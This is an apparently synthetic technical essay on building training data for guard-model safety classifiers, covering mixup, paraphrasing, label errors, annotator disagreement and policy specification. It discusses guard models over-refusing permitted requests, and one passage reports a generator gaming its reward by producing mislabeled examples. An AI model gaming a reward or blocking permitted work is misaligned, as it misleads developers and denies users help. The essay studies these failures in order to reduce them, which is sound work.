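# Synthetic Intermediate Examples in Safety Training Data: Do They Follow the Real Decision Boundary?

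## Why safety datasets are padded, and what can go wrong

A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a policy. It is usually a smaller language model that works alongside a chatbot or an AI agent. The operator decides whether an "unsafe" label blocks the request, logs it, sends it to a human reviewer or hands it to a less capable model. Developers train guard models on labelled examples, but most of the examples they can collect are easy to classify. Requests close to the line between allowed and forbidden are hard to find, so developers generate more. An intermediate example is a generated example meant to lie between, or close to, existing safe and unsafe examples.

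As a harmless example, suppose an operator writes one rule to help with locks unless the help would let someone into a place they have no right to enter. Now consider three requests.

- How does a lock work?
- How do I open my own front door when the lock has jammed?
- How do I get into my neighbour's home without anyone noticing?

The rule allows the request about the jammed door as clearly as it allows the question about how locks work. But the jammed-door request shares its topic and much of its vocabulary with the burglary request, so it is a hard negative, a safe example that looks like an unsafe one. If a guard model blocks it, the error is called over-refusal, because the policy allows the request.

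### Two boundaries

For each request $x$, a guard model computes a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe), and the operator picks a threshold, say 0.5, above which the request counts as unsafe. In training, a loss function measures the mismatch between the score and the example's label $y$, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. The written policy affects training only through the labels.

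The policy boundary is the line between safe and unsafe that informed people would draw when applying the written policy. The learned boundary is where the trained classifier switches between those labels. If the training data held only the question about how locks work and the one about the neighbour's home, both the real rule and "anything that mentions a home is unsafe" would fit it perfectly. The classifier's label for the jammed door would then depend on chance in training. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard models were trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, but even a million examples would not establish where the policy boundary is if they were all far from it.

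Sometimes the gap between the boundaries is deliberate. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. In August 2026, the company rewrote the classifier's written rules, made new training data from them and retrained it (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. A classifier that was just more permissive could produce the same drop, but Anthropic also checked that the new one still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research. The company kept a safety margin, a band of content that is very likely benign and that the classifier blocks anyway. Anyone building a dataset for such a system needs to know whether an "unsafe" label in that band means that the content is unsafe under the policy or that the operator blocks it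 as a precaution.

### Counting the errors

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 test requests, 100 as unsafe and 900 as safe. A guard model flags 80 of the unsafe requests and 45 of the safe ones.

| Measure | What it counts | Here |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate (FNR) | unsafe requests missed, out of all unsafe | 20/100 = 20% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | safe requests flagged, out of all safe | 45/900 = 5% |
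| F1 | twice the correct flags, divided by that same number plus both kinds of error | 160/(160 + 45 + 20) = 0.71 |
| AUROC | pairs of one unsafe and one safe request in which the unsafe one scores higher, out of all such pairs | see below |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires scores but no threshold. If three unsafe requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the unsafe request scores higher in five of the six unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

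F1 depends heavily on the share of requests that are safe. If the same guard model receives 9,000 safe requests instead of 900, with both error rates unchanged, its F1 drops from 0.71 to 0.25. All four measures also average over easy and hard cases. If 30 of the 900 safe requests concern jammed front doors, blocking all of them adds only 3.3 percentage points to the false-positive rate.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, reports that its smaller open guard model has an average F1 of 90.9 (out of 100) over seven benchmarks, with a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations. It flagged 78% of the potentially harmful ones, meaning those a stronger classifier had flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million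 harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios, for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions.

### Why borderline cases are scarce

Safety datasets are padded with synthetic examples partly because real requests near the decision boundary are rare. If one request in ten thousand fell near it, collecting a thousand of them would mean reading ten million. Privacy is another reason, since real requests belong to users. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) reports the same two problems outside safety, in sorting Portuguese legal communications. Labelled messages there are scarce and partly protected, so most of the training data is synthetic.

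Labels can also become outdated when policies change. After Anthropic rewrote its biology rules, old labels near the boundary may no longer have been correct. Public datasets pose a related problem. Astroware points out in *HaloGuard 1.0* that a collected dataset often reflects the labelling policy of whoever collected it. Astroware adds that many synthetic safety datasets contain too few benign requests worded like harmful ones, which are the requests that guard models over-refuse.

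The padding can be as large as the real data. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a training set of 78,358 samples, of which GPT-4 wrote 50.7% and a further 7.8% were deliberately difficult. The first batch of 6,400 difficult samples contained 3,000 dangerous documents that looked safe, 2,500 safe documents that looked dangerous, and only 900 true boundary cases, such as partially redacted files. The developers added the boundary cases because many errors occur at the boundary.

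### Four ways to make more

In mixing, a developer turns the question about how a lock works and the one about the neighbour's home into vectors, then takes a weighted average of the vectors and of their labels, using the same weights for both. An equal mix gets a label of 0.5. The result is a vector, so nobody can read it. It may also match a question that has a definite label of its own, such as the one about the jammed front door, a problem called manifold intrusion.

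Paraphrasing rewords an existing example, called the seed, to make a new one with the same label. For example, "How do I open my own front door when the lock has jammed?" might become "What's the way in when a front door won't open?" The paraphrase is still labeled "safe", even though it leaves out that the door belongs to the person asking.

Editing across the line means making the smallest change to a request that flips its label. For example, "my own front door" becomes "my neighbour's front door", while the rest of the request stays the same. The two requests form a counterfactual pair. *SafetyPairs* (2025) applies this method to images by editing unsafe images into closely matching safe ones. When training examples were scarce, classifiers trained with these added images outperformed those trained on ordinary unpaired images.

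A developer can also give a language model the policy and ask for requests near its edge. *BARRED* (2026) presents a method for training guard models this way from a policy and a few unlabelled examples. The generator in *Fence* (2026) receives a definition of the guard's purpose and some seeds, which it can vary to probe the boundary. For a rule about locks, the model might produce a request from a sibling shut out of the family home, or from a landlord whose tenant has stopped answering. The landlord's request is hard to label because the rule as written may not settle it, but the generated example will carry a label anyway.

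### What training does with the additions

Suppose there are $n$ real examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $m$ generated ones $(\tilde x_j, \tilde y_j)$. Write $f$ for the guard model's scoring function and $\ell$ for the loss. Training then looks for the $f$ that makes this average as small as possible:

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(f(\tilde x_j), \tilde y_j\big)\right]$$

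*Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) uses an average of this form, with an extra factor that removes generated examples rejected by a filter. Each generated example that passes the filter has the same weight as a real one, so with 1,000 real examples and 9,000 generated ones, the generated examples carry nine-tenths of the weight. Lowering the average helps on real traffic only if the generated inputs $\tilde x_j$ resemble real ones and the labels $\tilde y_j$ follow the policy.

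El Firdoussi and colleagues derive the share of wrong labels that a simple linear classifier can tolerate when trained on generated data alone. Let $\varepsilon$ be that share, and let the filter keep correctly labelled examples with probability $\phi$ and wrongly labelled ones with probability $\rho$. The amount the classifier can learn is proportional to $\phi(1-\varepsilon) - \rho\varepsilon$, which reaches zero at $\varepsilon = \phi/(\phi+\rho)$. Without a filter, that happens when half the labels are wrong. With $\phi = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.3$, it happens at 73%. These high thresholds depend on the assumption that errors are random and so largely cancel. A paraphraser that keeps dropping the word "my" makes the same error each time, and those errors add up.

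Correct labels are not enough either. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove that wherever generated inputs fail to cover real ones, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on the generated data and nearly always wrong on the uncovered real data. To build such a classifier, they had four image generators recreate photographs of big cats and bears, then trained a network on the generated pictures with correct labels and on the real photographs with inverted ones. It reached error rates of up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. The researchers acknowledge that nobody would get this network by accident. Across 90 ordinary architectures trained only on generated images, those that did better on generated pictures also tended to do better on real ones. Still, the construction works only because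 a network can tell generated pictures from real ones, even when the generated ones look like photographs to a person.

*High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (2025) gives a partial theoretical answer to how closely generated data must resemble real data. If the mix includes a reasonable amount of real data, a generated set with the wrong average does no harm, but one with the wrong spread does. By analogy, generated lock requests that are a little too long should matter less than ones that all follow one template.

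The most direct evidence from a safety classifier comes from *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), for which Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple generated a million queries, 200,000 of them paraphrases. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user conversations, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.59 with the first 100,000 additions, then fell to 0.55 with the full million. When the team kept only generated queries whose numerical representations were close to those of real ToxicChat examples, F1 reached 0.77. Because the selection and the test both used ToxicChat, some of that gain is probably specific to that benchmark.

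Generated examples can also be harmless but nearly useless. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), a study of trauma images, found that classifiers trained on real images recognised hand-picked generated images more reliably than matched real ones. The generators had produced textbook cases, which add little to a dataset that lacks borderline examples.

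### Wrong labels and telltale wording

The more damaging failures are label errors and artifacts. A label error is a generated example whose assigned label differs from the correct label under the policy, which moves the boundary the classifier learns. An artifact is a feature produced by the way the data were made that predicts the label in the dataset but not in real use, so the classifier can rely on it instead of learning the policy boundary.

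Suppose a developer asks a language model for unsafe requests about locks and it returns "How do locksmiths open a door without the key?" If a few hundred requests like this are labeled unsafe, they will teach the guard model to refuse apprentice locksmiths and people who are locked out. Now suppose every label is correct, but the unsafe requests all begin with "I need to" and the safe ones with "Could you explain". The guard model can bring its loss close to zero by using only the opening words and ignoring who owns the door. If it does, it will let through a burglar whose request begins with "Could you explain".

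When Ilin and colleagues rewarded their generator for queries that were difficult for the classifier, it soon began producing unsafe text labeled "safe" and the reverse, because that was the easiest way to earn the reward. An ordinarily fine-tuned generator had already lowered F1 on ToxicChat from 0.69 to 0.57, and two rounds of the reward lowered it to 0.47. They also used censored language models to write safe queries and uncensored ones to write unsafe queries. This carries the opposite risk, because it ties each label to the phrasing habits of one group of models.

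An early version of Astroware's HaloGuard dataset included translations of only the harmful prompts. The labels could all have been correct, but the guard model learned from this artifact that non-Latin script meant danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. *HaloGuard 1.0* explains that Astroware fixed this by including translations of harmless prompts too.

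A reviewer who reads generated examples one at a time can catch label errors, but would have approved every harmful translation in Astroware's set, because the problem was what the other class lacked. The legal sorting system in *Narrow Decision Models* therefore has a separate check for each kind of fault. The first uses a classifier to predict the labels from surface features such as length or the presence of a phrase, and the classifier must do no better than chance. The second uses a classifier to identify the type of legal act in each text template, and the developers rewrite any template that reads as a different act from the one intended. If a set of lock requests had correct labels but every unsafe request was longer than twenty words, it would pass the template check and fail the surface-feature check.

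## Deciding where the line lies before generating anything

A reviewer needs a standard for checking the label on a generated request. The one-line rule about locks doesn't settle the case of the landlord whose tenant has stopped answering, and generating 500 more requests like it would only repeat the first guess about how to label it. Changing the line later also takes more work, because developers must retrain a traditional classifier whenever its policy changes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

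### What "cyber" leaves open

A labeller who has only the category name "cyber" knows which topic to watch but not which requests to allow. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed two kinds of blocked work. Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, has little or no defensive purpose. High-risk dual use, such as exploiting a vulnerability, has a defensive purpose, and defenders could apply for an exemption. By October, Anthropic had three tiers of approved access, which its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out roughly as follows.

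| Who may do it | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Anyone | reviewing code, patching known issues, triaging alerts |
| Defense Access | malware analysis, incident response, validating vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access | exploit development, authorised penetration testing |
| Specialized Access | authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Nobody | extortion, denial-of-service attacks, anything with stated malicious intent |

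A request to write a working exploit for a known flaw should be labeled "unsafe" from an ordinary account but "safe" from a penetration-testing firm with Red Team Access, unless the firm mentions extorting somebody. If a developer generates only the text of the request, without recording who is asking, the example has no single correct label. The simplest fix is to store the asker's tier with each example and include it in the guard model's input.

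Records of past blocks can't establish where the line lies. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a user who runs into a block has not necessarily broken the rules. A developer who labels old traffic by what a safeguard blocked is copying the safeguard's learned boundary, including its safety margin.

### Writing down both sides

A usable policy describes what it permits as carefully as what it forbids. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 84 such specifications, which a language model drafted and safety experts revised. Each contains a definition, the principles behind it, the behaviours it forbids and those it permits. For the lock rule, the forbidden behaviours would include giving instructions for opening a door that the asker has no right to open. The permitted ones would include explaining how locks work in general, helping with the asker's own front door and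 answering questions from apprentice locksmiths. The rule should also cover the landlord, perhaps by allowing help only in an emergency or after proper notice. It is better to decide this before generating hundreds of examples about landlords.

Even a well-worded specification may be too general to settle individual cases. Li and colleagues compared an automatic judge's labels with human labels on 236 model responses. The labels matched on 87.29% of responses when the judge had a generic safety prompt, and on 86.86%, one response fewer, when it had the relevant specification. Agreement rose to 95.34% only when each prompt came with its own rubric, which listed the specific harms a response might do and the exemptions from each. The experiment tested judges and did not train a guard model, but it suggests that a developer should attach decided cases to each clause of a specification, since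 the specification alone did not improve agreement.

### Intent, detail and context

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had annotators write one sentence about what the user wanted before labelling each prompt. One prompt described a dystopian setting and a seasoned sharpshooter, but the request was for aiming tips in a video game, and the annotator marked it completely safe. A short request for an insult about someone's hairy back was marked completely harmful. They then trained two versions of the same small model. The version that wrote out the intent before the label averaged an F1 of 0.750 on two validation sets, against 0.668 for the version that gave only the label.

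A policy that depends on intent also has to define what counts as evidence of intent. Ferrao and colleagues told annotators to infer the user's goal from the prompt alone. Without such a rule, one annotator will attribute the prompt about the jammed front door to a burglar and another will attribute it to a tired parent.

Wording is an unreliable guide to intent, though. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

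OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing puts more weight on detail. The test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm, a threshold OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". The policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not targeted, actionable help. Intent can still override detail, because a user who announces a plan to hurt someone gets a refusal even for information that the policy would otherwise allow.

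The line also depends on context, including who is asking and what came earlier in the conversation. The developer must decide whether the label describes the prompt, the response or the whole exchange. For example, if a model politely refuses a harmful question, the prompt is unsafe but the response is safe.

### Two labels or more

Yuan and colleagues argue that a comply-or-refuse line suits dual-use requests badly, because the same question can be harmless to answer in outline and dangerous to answer in full. They trained models to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each response earned

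$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation sets $s$ to zero and wipes out the reward, while a borderline one only reduces it.

In an experiment that changed only the safety training, outside reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. OpenAI also compared GPT-5, which had the new training, with o3 on biology prompts. Among GPT-5's unsafe responses, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the two models differ in many other ways.

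These results concern assistants that write answers. A guard model that reads only the prompt can't account for how detailed the answer will be, so if the policy depends on the level of detail, the developer should also generate and label responses. Alternatively, the developer can add a third label for prompts, and the operator can send prompts with that label to a more restricted model.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) divided unsafe content into three levels by the reach of the harm and the response it would require. Minor harm is short-lived and people recover without outside help, moderate harm requires professionals or the authorities, and severe harm strains national or international resources. The paper's classifier separated safe from unsafe content with an F1 of 0.93, but its F1 was only 0.49 on minor harm, compared with 0.81 on moderate and 0.67 on severe.

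In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) defined a safe level 0 and, separately for each of 11 topics, four levels of severity. For invasion of privacy, level 1 is discussion, level 2 is general instruction, level 3 is detailed instruction, and level 4 is instruction that someone could act on directly. They tested seven models on responses at each level. The models flagged between 6.5% and 21.1% of responses at level 1 and between 65.6% and 96.7% at level 4.

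The low figure for level 1 may reflect a disagreement about policy rather than a failure. Yin and colleagues left level 1 out of their own binary training data because including it hurt performance on other benchmarks, probably because those benchmarks' policies treat level 1 responses as safe. A developer who pools several public datasets under the single label "unsafe" brings this conflict into the training data without noticing it.

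An ordinary guard model's score doesn't work well as a substitute for grading severity. Scores from Meta's LlamaGuard3 put responses in the wrong order of severity for 56 of the 279 queries for which Yin and colleagues had several responses, and their own model did so for 80.

Severity also differs from closeness to the line. A petty insult can be mild but plainly forbidden. Informed people may disagree at length about whether a virology question is acceptable. Someone who generates "level 2" responses to fill the space between safe and unsafe may therefore get many mild cases that are easy to classify.

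Alibaba's Qwen team came closer to grading uncertainty in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which adds a "controversial" class for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. The team split its training data in half and trained a stricter and a looser model on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team classed any example on which the two models disagreed as "controversial". The report is inconsistent about which ratio gives the stricter model, so anyone copying the method should check which one does.

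The recipe takes little effort, but it finds the places where a learned boundary moves when the training mix changes, whether or not any person would find those cases debatable. If both models had learned that any mention of a home is unsafe, they would both label the jammed front door example unsafe, and it would never enter the class.

The "controversial" class shows how much benchmarks differ in where the line falls. On ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores an F1 of 68.9 if "controversial" counts as unsafe and 82.8 if it counts as safe. On the Aegis benchmark, the order reverses, with 91.4 if it counts as unsafe and 76.0 if it counts as safe. A developer who stores the graded label and converts it to two classes only at training time can move the line later without relabelling everything.

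### How often people disagree

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two annotators would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $A_e$ the share expected by chance. Ferrao and colleagues found a kappa of 0.55 between people labelling difficult prompts as safe or harmful. If the two labels are about equally common, $A_e$ is 0.5 and $A_o$ is about 0.78, so two annotators disagree on more than one prompt in five.

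The same annotators often disagreed with the original labels on the prompts, which Ferrao and colleagues had taken from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. The annotators changed the binary label on 27.5% of prompts, with 15.2% of all prompts going from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The new labels seem to be better, since training a classifier on the same prompts with the human labels instead of the originals modestly raised its average F1, from 0.800 to 0.811.

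In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to judge each sampled item from a dataset in 13 language settings. Individual judgments matched the dataset's label 88.1% of the time for simple queries but only 72.6% for responses written to lie near the policy boundary. Queries and responses differ in other ways, so closeness to the boundary may not explain the whole drop. But the researchers had already discarded every item on which fewer than four of five language models agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

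Replacing human annotators with models reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons, and any two models disagreed on 10–20% of items. Developers can also have models debate a label before accepting it, but those models need a written definition of the line just as human annotators do.

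### Building the human-labelled boundary set

A human-labelled boundary set contains real or realistic borderline cases that the developer keeps out of training. Before generating any examples, the developer uses the set to check whether the policy is clear enough to generate from. Later, the developer uses it to test the guard model.

Selecting prompts for which a classifier gives uncertain predictions is an efficient way to find borderline cases. Ferrao and colleagues trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix and kept prompts from the rest whose average predicted chance of being harmful lay between 0.35 and 0.65. Of the selected prompts, 70.1% were adversarial, meaning they were written to disguise a request or trick a model. But this method finds prompts near the classifiers' boundary, which may differ from the policy's. It would have missed the early HaloGuard model's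 confident errors on harmless Chinese text, for example. The set therefore also needs cases chosen by going through the policy clause by clause, plus a random sample of traffic. Appeals from blocked users are useful too, although they reveal only requests that were wrongly blocked.

Much of Ferrao and colleagues' labelling procedure is worth copying. Six annotators first labelled the same 30 prompts as a pilot, and only then did the researchers settle the guidelines. Annotators did not see the original labels or each other's answers. They labelled each prompt "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful", and could also flag it for removal. These flags account for most of the 11.4% of annotations that the researchers dropped.

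Giving each annotator a different slice of the uncertainty band is a less attractive choice, because an unusually strict annotator would make one slice look more harmful than its neighbours. Random assignment avoids this. Only 225 of the 1,275 prompts in the final dataset had more than one annotator. That is reasonable for training data, but every case in a test set should have several.

The developer should store every annotator's vote, because a 6–4 split and a 10–0 split give the same majority label but call for different treatment. Oesterling and colleagues trace disagreement to three causes, each with its own remedy. If annotators misunderstood the task, they need better instructions. If the policy is ambiguous, somebody should rewrite it. If people hold different values, the operator has to decide whose view to follow.

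They looked for these causes in a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. For each rater, they trained a small model with readable rules and compared its rules with those of a model trained on experts' labels. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user was hostile, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy didn't make clear whether that was enough. Demographic groups also differed, for example over how a chatbot should handle someone who believes the Earth is flat, and a majority vote would have hidden all three kinds of disagreement.

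If annotators split evenly on the landlord case because the lock rule doesn't cover tenants, adding more annotators won't help. The rule needs another sentence about tenants before any examples are generated.

### How one-sided errors move the boundary

Take a group of similar requests, and let $p$ be the true chance that one of them is unsafe under the policy. For a single contested request, $p$ can stand for the share of informed people who would call it unsafe. Let $a$ be the share of unsafe cases that the dataset labels safe, and $b$ the share of safe cases that it labels unsafe. The rate of "unsafe" labels in the data is then

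$$q = (1-a)p + b(1-p) = b + (1-a-b)p$$

A classifier that fits its data well learns $q$, since it never sees $p$. With a threshold of 0.5, it changes its verdict where $q = 0.5$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p^* = \frac{0.5 - b}{1 - a - b}$$

provided that $a + b$ is less than 1. Suppose the labelling process misses 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. With $a = 0.30$ and $b = 0.05$, the crossing moves from 0.50 to $0.45/0.65$, or about 0.69. The guard model will now pass requests that six in ten informed people would call unsafe.

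If $a = b$ and both are below one half, $p^*$ stays at 0.5, which is why the random errors in El Firdoussi and colleagues' analysis did so little damage. If $a$ alone reaches 0.5, $p^*$ reaches 1 and the classifier flags nothing in the contested region. Adding one correctly labelled real example for every nine generated ones on each side lowers the effective error rates to 0.27 and 0.045, but this only brings $p^*$ back to 0.66.

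In principle, the operator can correct the shift by changing the threshold. At $p = 0.5$ the rate of "unsafe" labels is $(1 - a + b)/2$, or 0.375 in this example, so a threshold of 0.375 moves the crossing back to $p = 0.5$. This requires good estimates of $a$ and $b$, which have to come from people relabeling a random sample of generated examples.

Suppose an audit of 200 examples finds 20 wrong labels. The 95% margin of error is

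$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.042$$

so the true error rate is probably between 6% and 14%. Halving the margin would take 800 examples. The formula also assumes independent examples, and 200 paraphrases of ten seeds are much less informative than 200 unrelated requests.

That overall rate can hide the errors that matter most, which are those near the line. If 8 of 160 easy examples and 12 of 40 borderline examples have wrong labels, the error rate is 5% on the easy examples and 30% on the borderline ones. Auditors also disagree most about borderline examples, so a single auditor would count some labels as errors that a second would call correct.

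The error rates in the two directions also need separate estimates, each from a smaller sample. If 100 borderline examples are truly unsafe and the dataset labels 30 of them safe, the margin of error on $a$ is about 9 percentage points. With $b$ still at 0.05, the crossing could be between 0.61 and 0.80. A developer with that result should fix the labels before adjusting any threshold.

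## Mixing two examples into one

Mixup, the standard way of mixing examples, sets each label with a formula, without anybody applying the policy. A reviewer who doubts a label can't check it by rereading the request, because mixup doesn't produce a written one.

Take two examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, with label 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. Their mix is

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

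The training program repeatedly draws a new weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, usually from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. At $\alpha = 1$, every weight is equally likely. A smaller $\alpha$ makes weights near 0 or 1 more likely, so most mixes are near-copies of one seed, while a larger $\alpha$ makes even blends more likely. If $x_i$ is unsafe, $x_j$ is safe and $\lambda$ is 0.7, the mix gets a label of 0.7.

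Developers can average two photographs pixel by pixel, but no word lies halfway between "lock" and "neighbour", so for sentences they average the vectors that a network computes from the words. *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification* (2019) describes two methods. The first pads both sentences to the same length and averages their word vectors position by position. For "How does a lock work?" and "How do I get into my neighbour's home?", it averages the vectors for "lock" and "get", which both come fourth. The second averages the two finished sentence vectors just before the network's last step. *MixText* (2020) picks a layer at random, averages the two sentences' vectors there and passes the result through the remaining layers.

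Sentence vectors also change as the network trains, so the midpoint between two requests may be different in the third hour than in the first.

### Where averaging puts the line

Suppose every request has a severity $s$ between 0 and 1, and the policy forbids only requests above 0.8. The developer has harmless requests at 0 and clearly forbidden ones at 1. Suppose also that mixing two vectors mixes their severities in the same proportion, which is a generous assumption. A mix with weight $\lambda$ on the forbidden request then has severity $\lambda$ and label $\lambda$. A classifier that fits these labels learns the score $f(s) = s$.

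| Severity | Averaged label | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | safe | safe |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | unsafe | safe |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | unsafe | safe |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | unsafe | unsafe |

The learned boundary is at 0.5 and the policy boundary is at 0.8, so the guard model wrongly blocks everything in between. If requests were spread evenly over the scale, it would refuse three in eight safe ones. The training loss would not show this error, because the classifier has fitted its labels perfectly.

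Raising the threshold to 0.8 fixes this toy case. But a real guard model covers many topics, and the policy's line may fall at 0.8 for lock-picking and 0.95 for insults, so no single threshold suits both. To find the right threshold for each topic, the operator would need people to label borderline cases, which mixing was supposed to make unnecessary.

In this setting the learned boundary depends only on the seeds. With safe seeds at severity $a$ and unsafe ones at $b$, it falls at $(a+b)/2$. Seeds at 0.2 and 0.9 put it at 0.55, and seeds at 0.7 and 0.9 put it at 0.8. If the policy boundary lies between $a$ and $b$, the learned boundary differs from it by at most $(b-a)/2$. Using seeds with closer severities therefore lowers the maximum error, but someone first has to find and label examples near the policy boundary.

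A single hard negative can make a large difference. Add one real safe request at severity 0.7 to the seeds at 0 and 1. Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022), in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality*, show that on a one-dimensional scale the best-fitting score at any point is an average of the labels of all the mixes that land there. Between 0.7 and 1, two kinds of mix land. Those made from the seeds at 0 and 1 have label $s$. Those made from the seeds at 0.7 and 1 have label $(s-0.7)/0.3$, and they lie more densely, by a factor of $1/0.3$, because they share a shorter stretch. If all pairs are equally common and all weights equally likely, the score reaches 0.5 where

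$$\frac{\frac{1}{0.3}\cdot\frac{s-0.7}{0.3} + s}{\frac{1}{0.3}+1} = 0.5$$

which gives $s \approx 0.82$. The boundary has moved from 0.5 almost to where the policy wants it. But a classifier that simply got the three real requests right, without any mixing, would also have had its boundary somewhere between 0.7 and 1. The improvement came from the person who labelled the request at 0.7.

### Manifold intrusion

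The severity case assumes that requests line up from harmless to forbidden. But the region a class occupies, its manifold, can be curved or in several pieces, so a straight line between two examples may cross another class. A mix made at that point gets the wrong label, a problem called manifold intrusion.

*GenLabel* (Sohn, Shang and colleagues, 2022) gives a minimal example with three points on a line. The points at −1 and +1 belong to class A, and the point at 0 belongs to class B. An even mix of the two A points lands on the B point but is labeled A, so the training data contradicts itself. The paper compares the classifier that best fits all the mixes with the one that best fits only mixes of A with B, which cannot cause this conflict. The margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest real example, was 7/16 for the classifier fit to all the mixes and 1/2, the largest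 possible, for the one fit only to mixes of A with B.

Mixing two safe requests can also produce a wrong label. "How do locksmiths open a door without the key?" and "My neighbour is away, how often should I water her plants?" are both safe, so their midpoint is labelled 0. But that midpoint could land among requests about getting into a neighbour's house while she is away.

A margin that shrinks by a sixteenth may not change how any example is classified, so Sohn and colleagues also measured accuracy on 38 real datasets with more than two classes and at most 20 features each. They compared ordinary mixup with mixup that left out intruding mixes, defined as those whose nearest real example had a label that neither seed had. Leaving out those mixes raised accuracy by more than 1% on 24 datasets and changed it by no more than 1% on the other 14. Intrusion did far more harm on an artificial dataset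 in which each of two classes consists of two separate circles, where accuracy was about 34 percentage points lower with mixup than without it.

If a guard model has only two labels, that nearest-neighbour test can never flag a mix of a safe seed and an unsafe one, however wrong the averaged label is. The nearest real example must share its label with one of the seeds. The test can catch intrusion between two safe seeds or two unsafe ones, and it becomes more useful if the guard model sorts unsafe requests into categories such as weapons and fraud.

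Averaged labels can also be a poor choice for mixes that don't intrude. After removing intruding mixes, Sohn and colleagues replaced the straight-line label with an S-shaped one, which stays close to the nearer seed's label and changes quickly in the middle. On 160 datasets, a simple linear classifier did better with the S-shaped labels on 87, equally well on 23 and worse on 50. The S-shaped label doesn't change the severity case, because it is also 0.5 at an even mix.

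Their main remedy, which gives the paper its name, estimates from the real data how densely each class occupies each part of the space. If $p_c(\tilde x)$ is the estimated density of class $c$ at the mix, its new label for that class is

$$\tilde y_c = \frac{p_c(\tilde x)}{\sum_{k} p_{k}(\tilde x)}$$

In the three-point example, the mislabeled mix gets the right label if the estimate puts most of the density at 0 in class B. In the severity case, with safe seeds clustered around 0 and unsafe ones equally tightly around 1, the two densities are equal at 0.5, so the boundary stays where it was. The method can fix mixes that contradict real examples the developer already has, but it can't find a boundary that no example marks.

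### Close pairs and empty space

Since distant pairs can do the most damage, one remedy is to make them count for less. Baena and colleagues call theirs Local Mixup. It multiplies the loss on each mix by a weight that shrinks with the distance $d_{ij}$ between the seeds:

$$L = \sum_{i,j} e^{-\beta d_{ij}}\,\ell\big(f(\tilde x_{ij}), \tilde y_{ij}\big)$$

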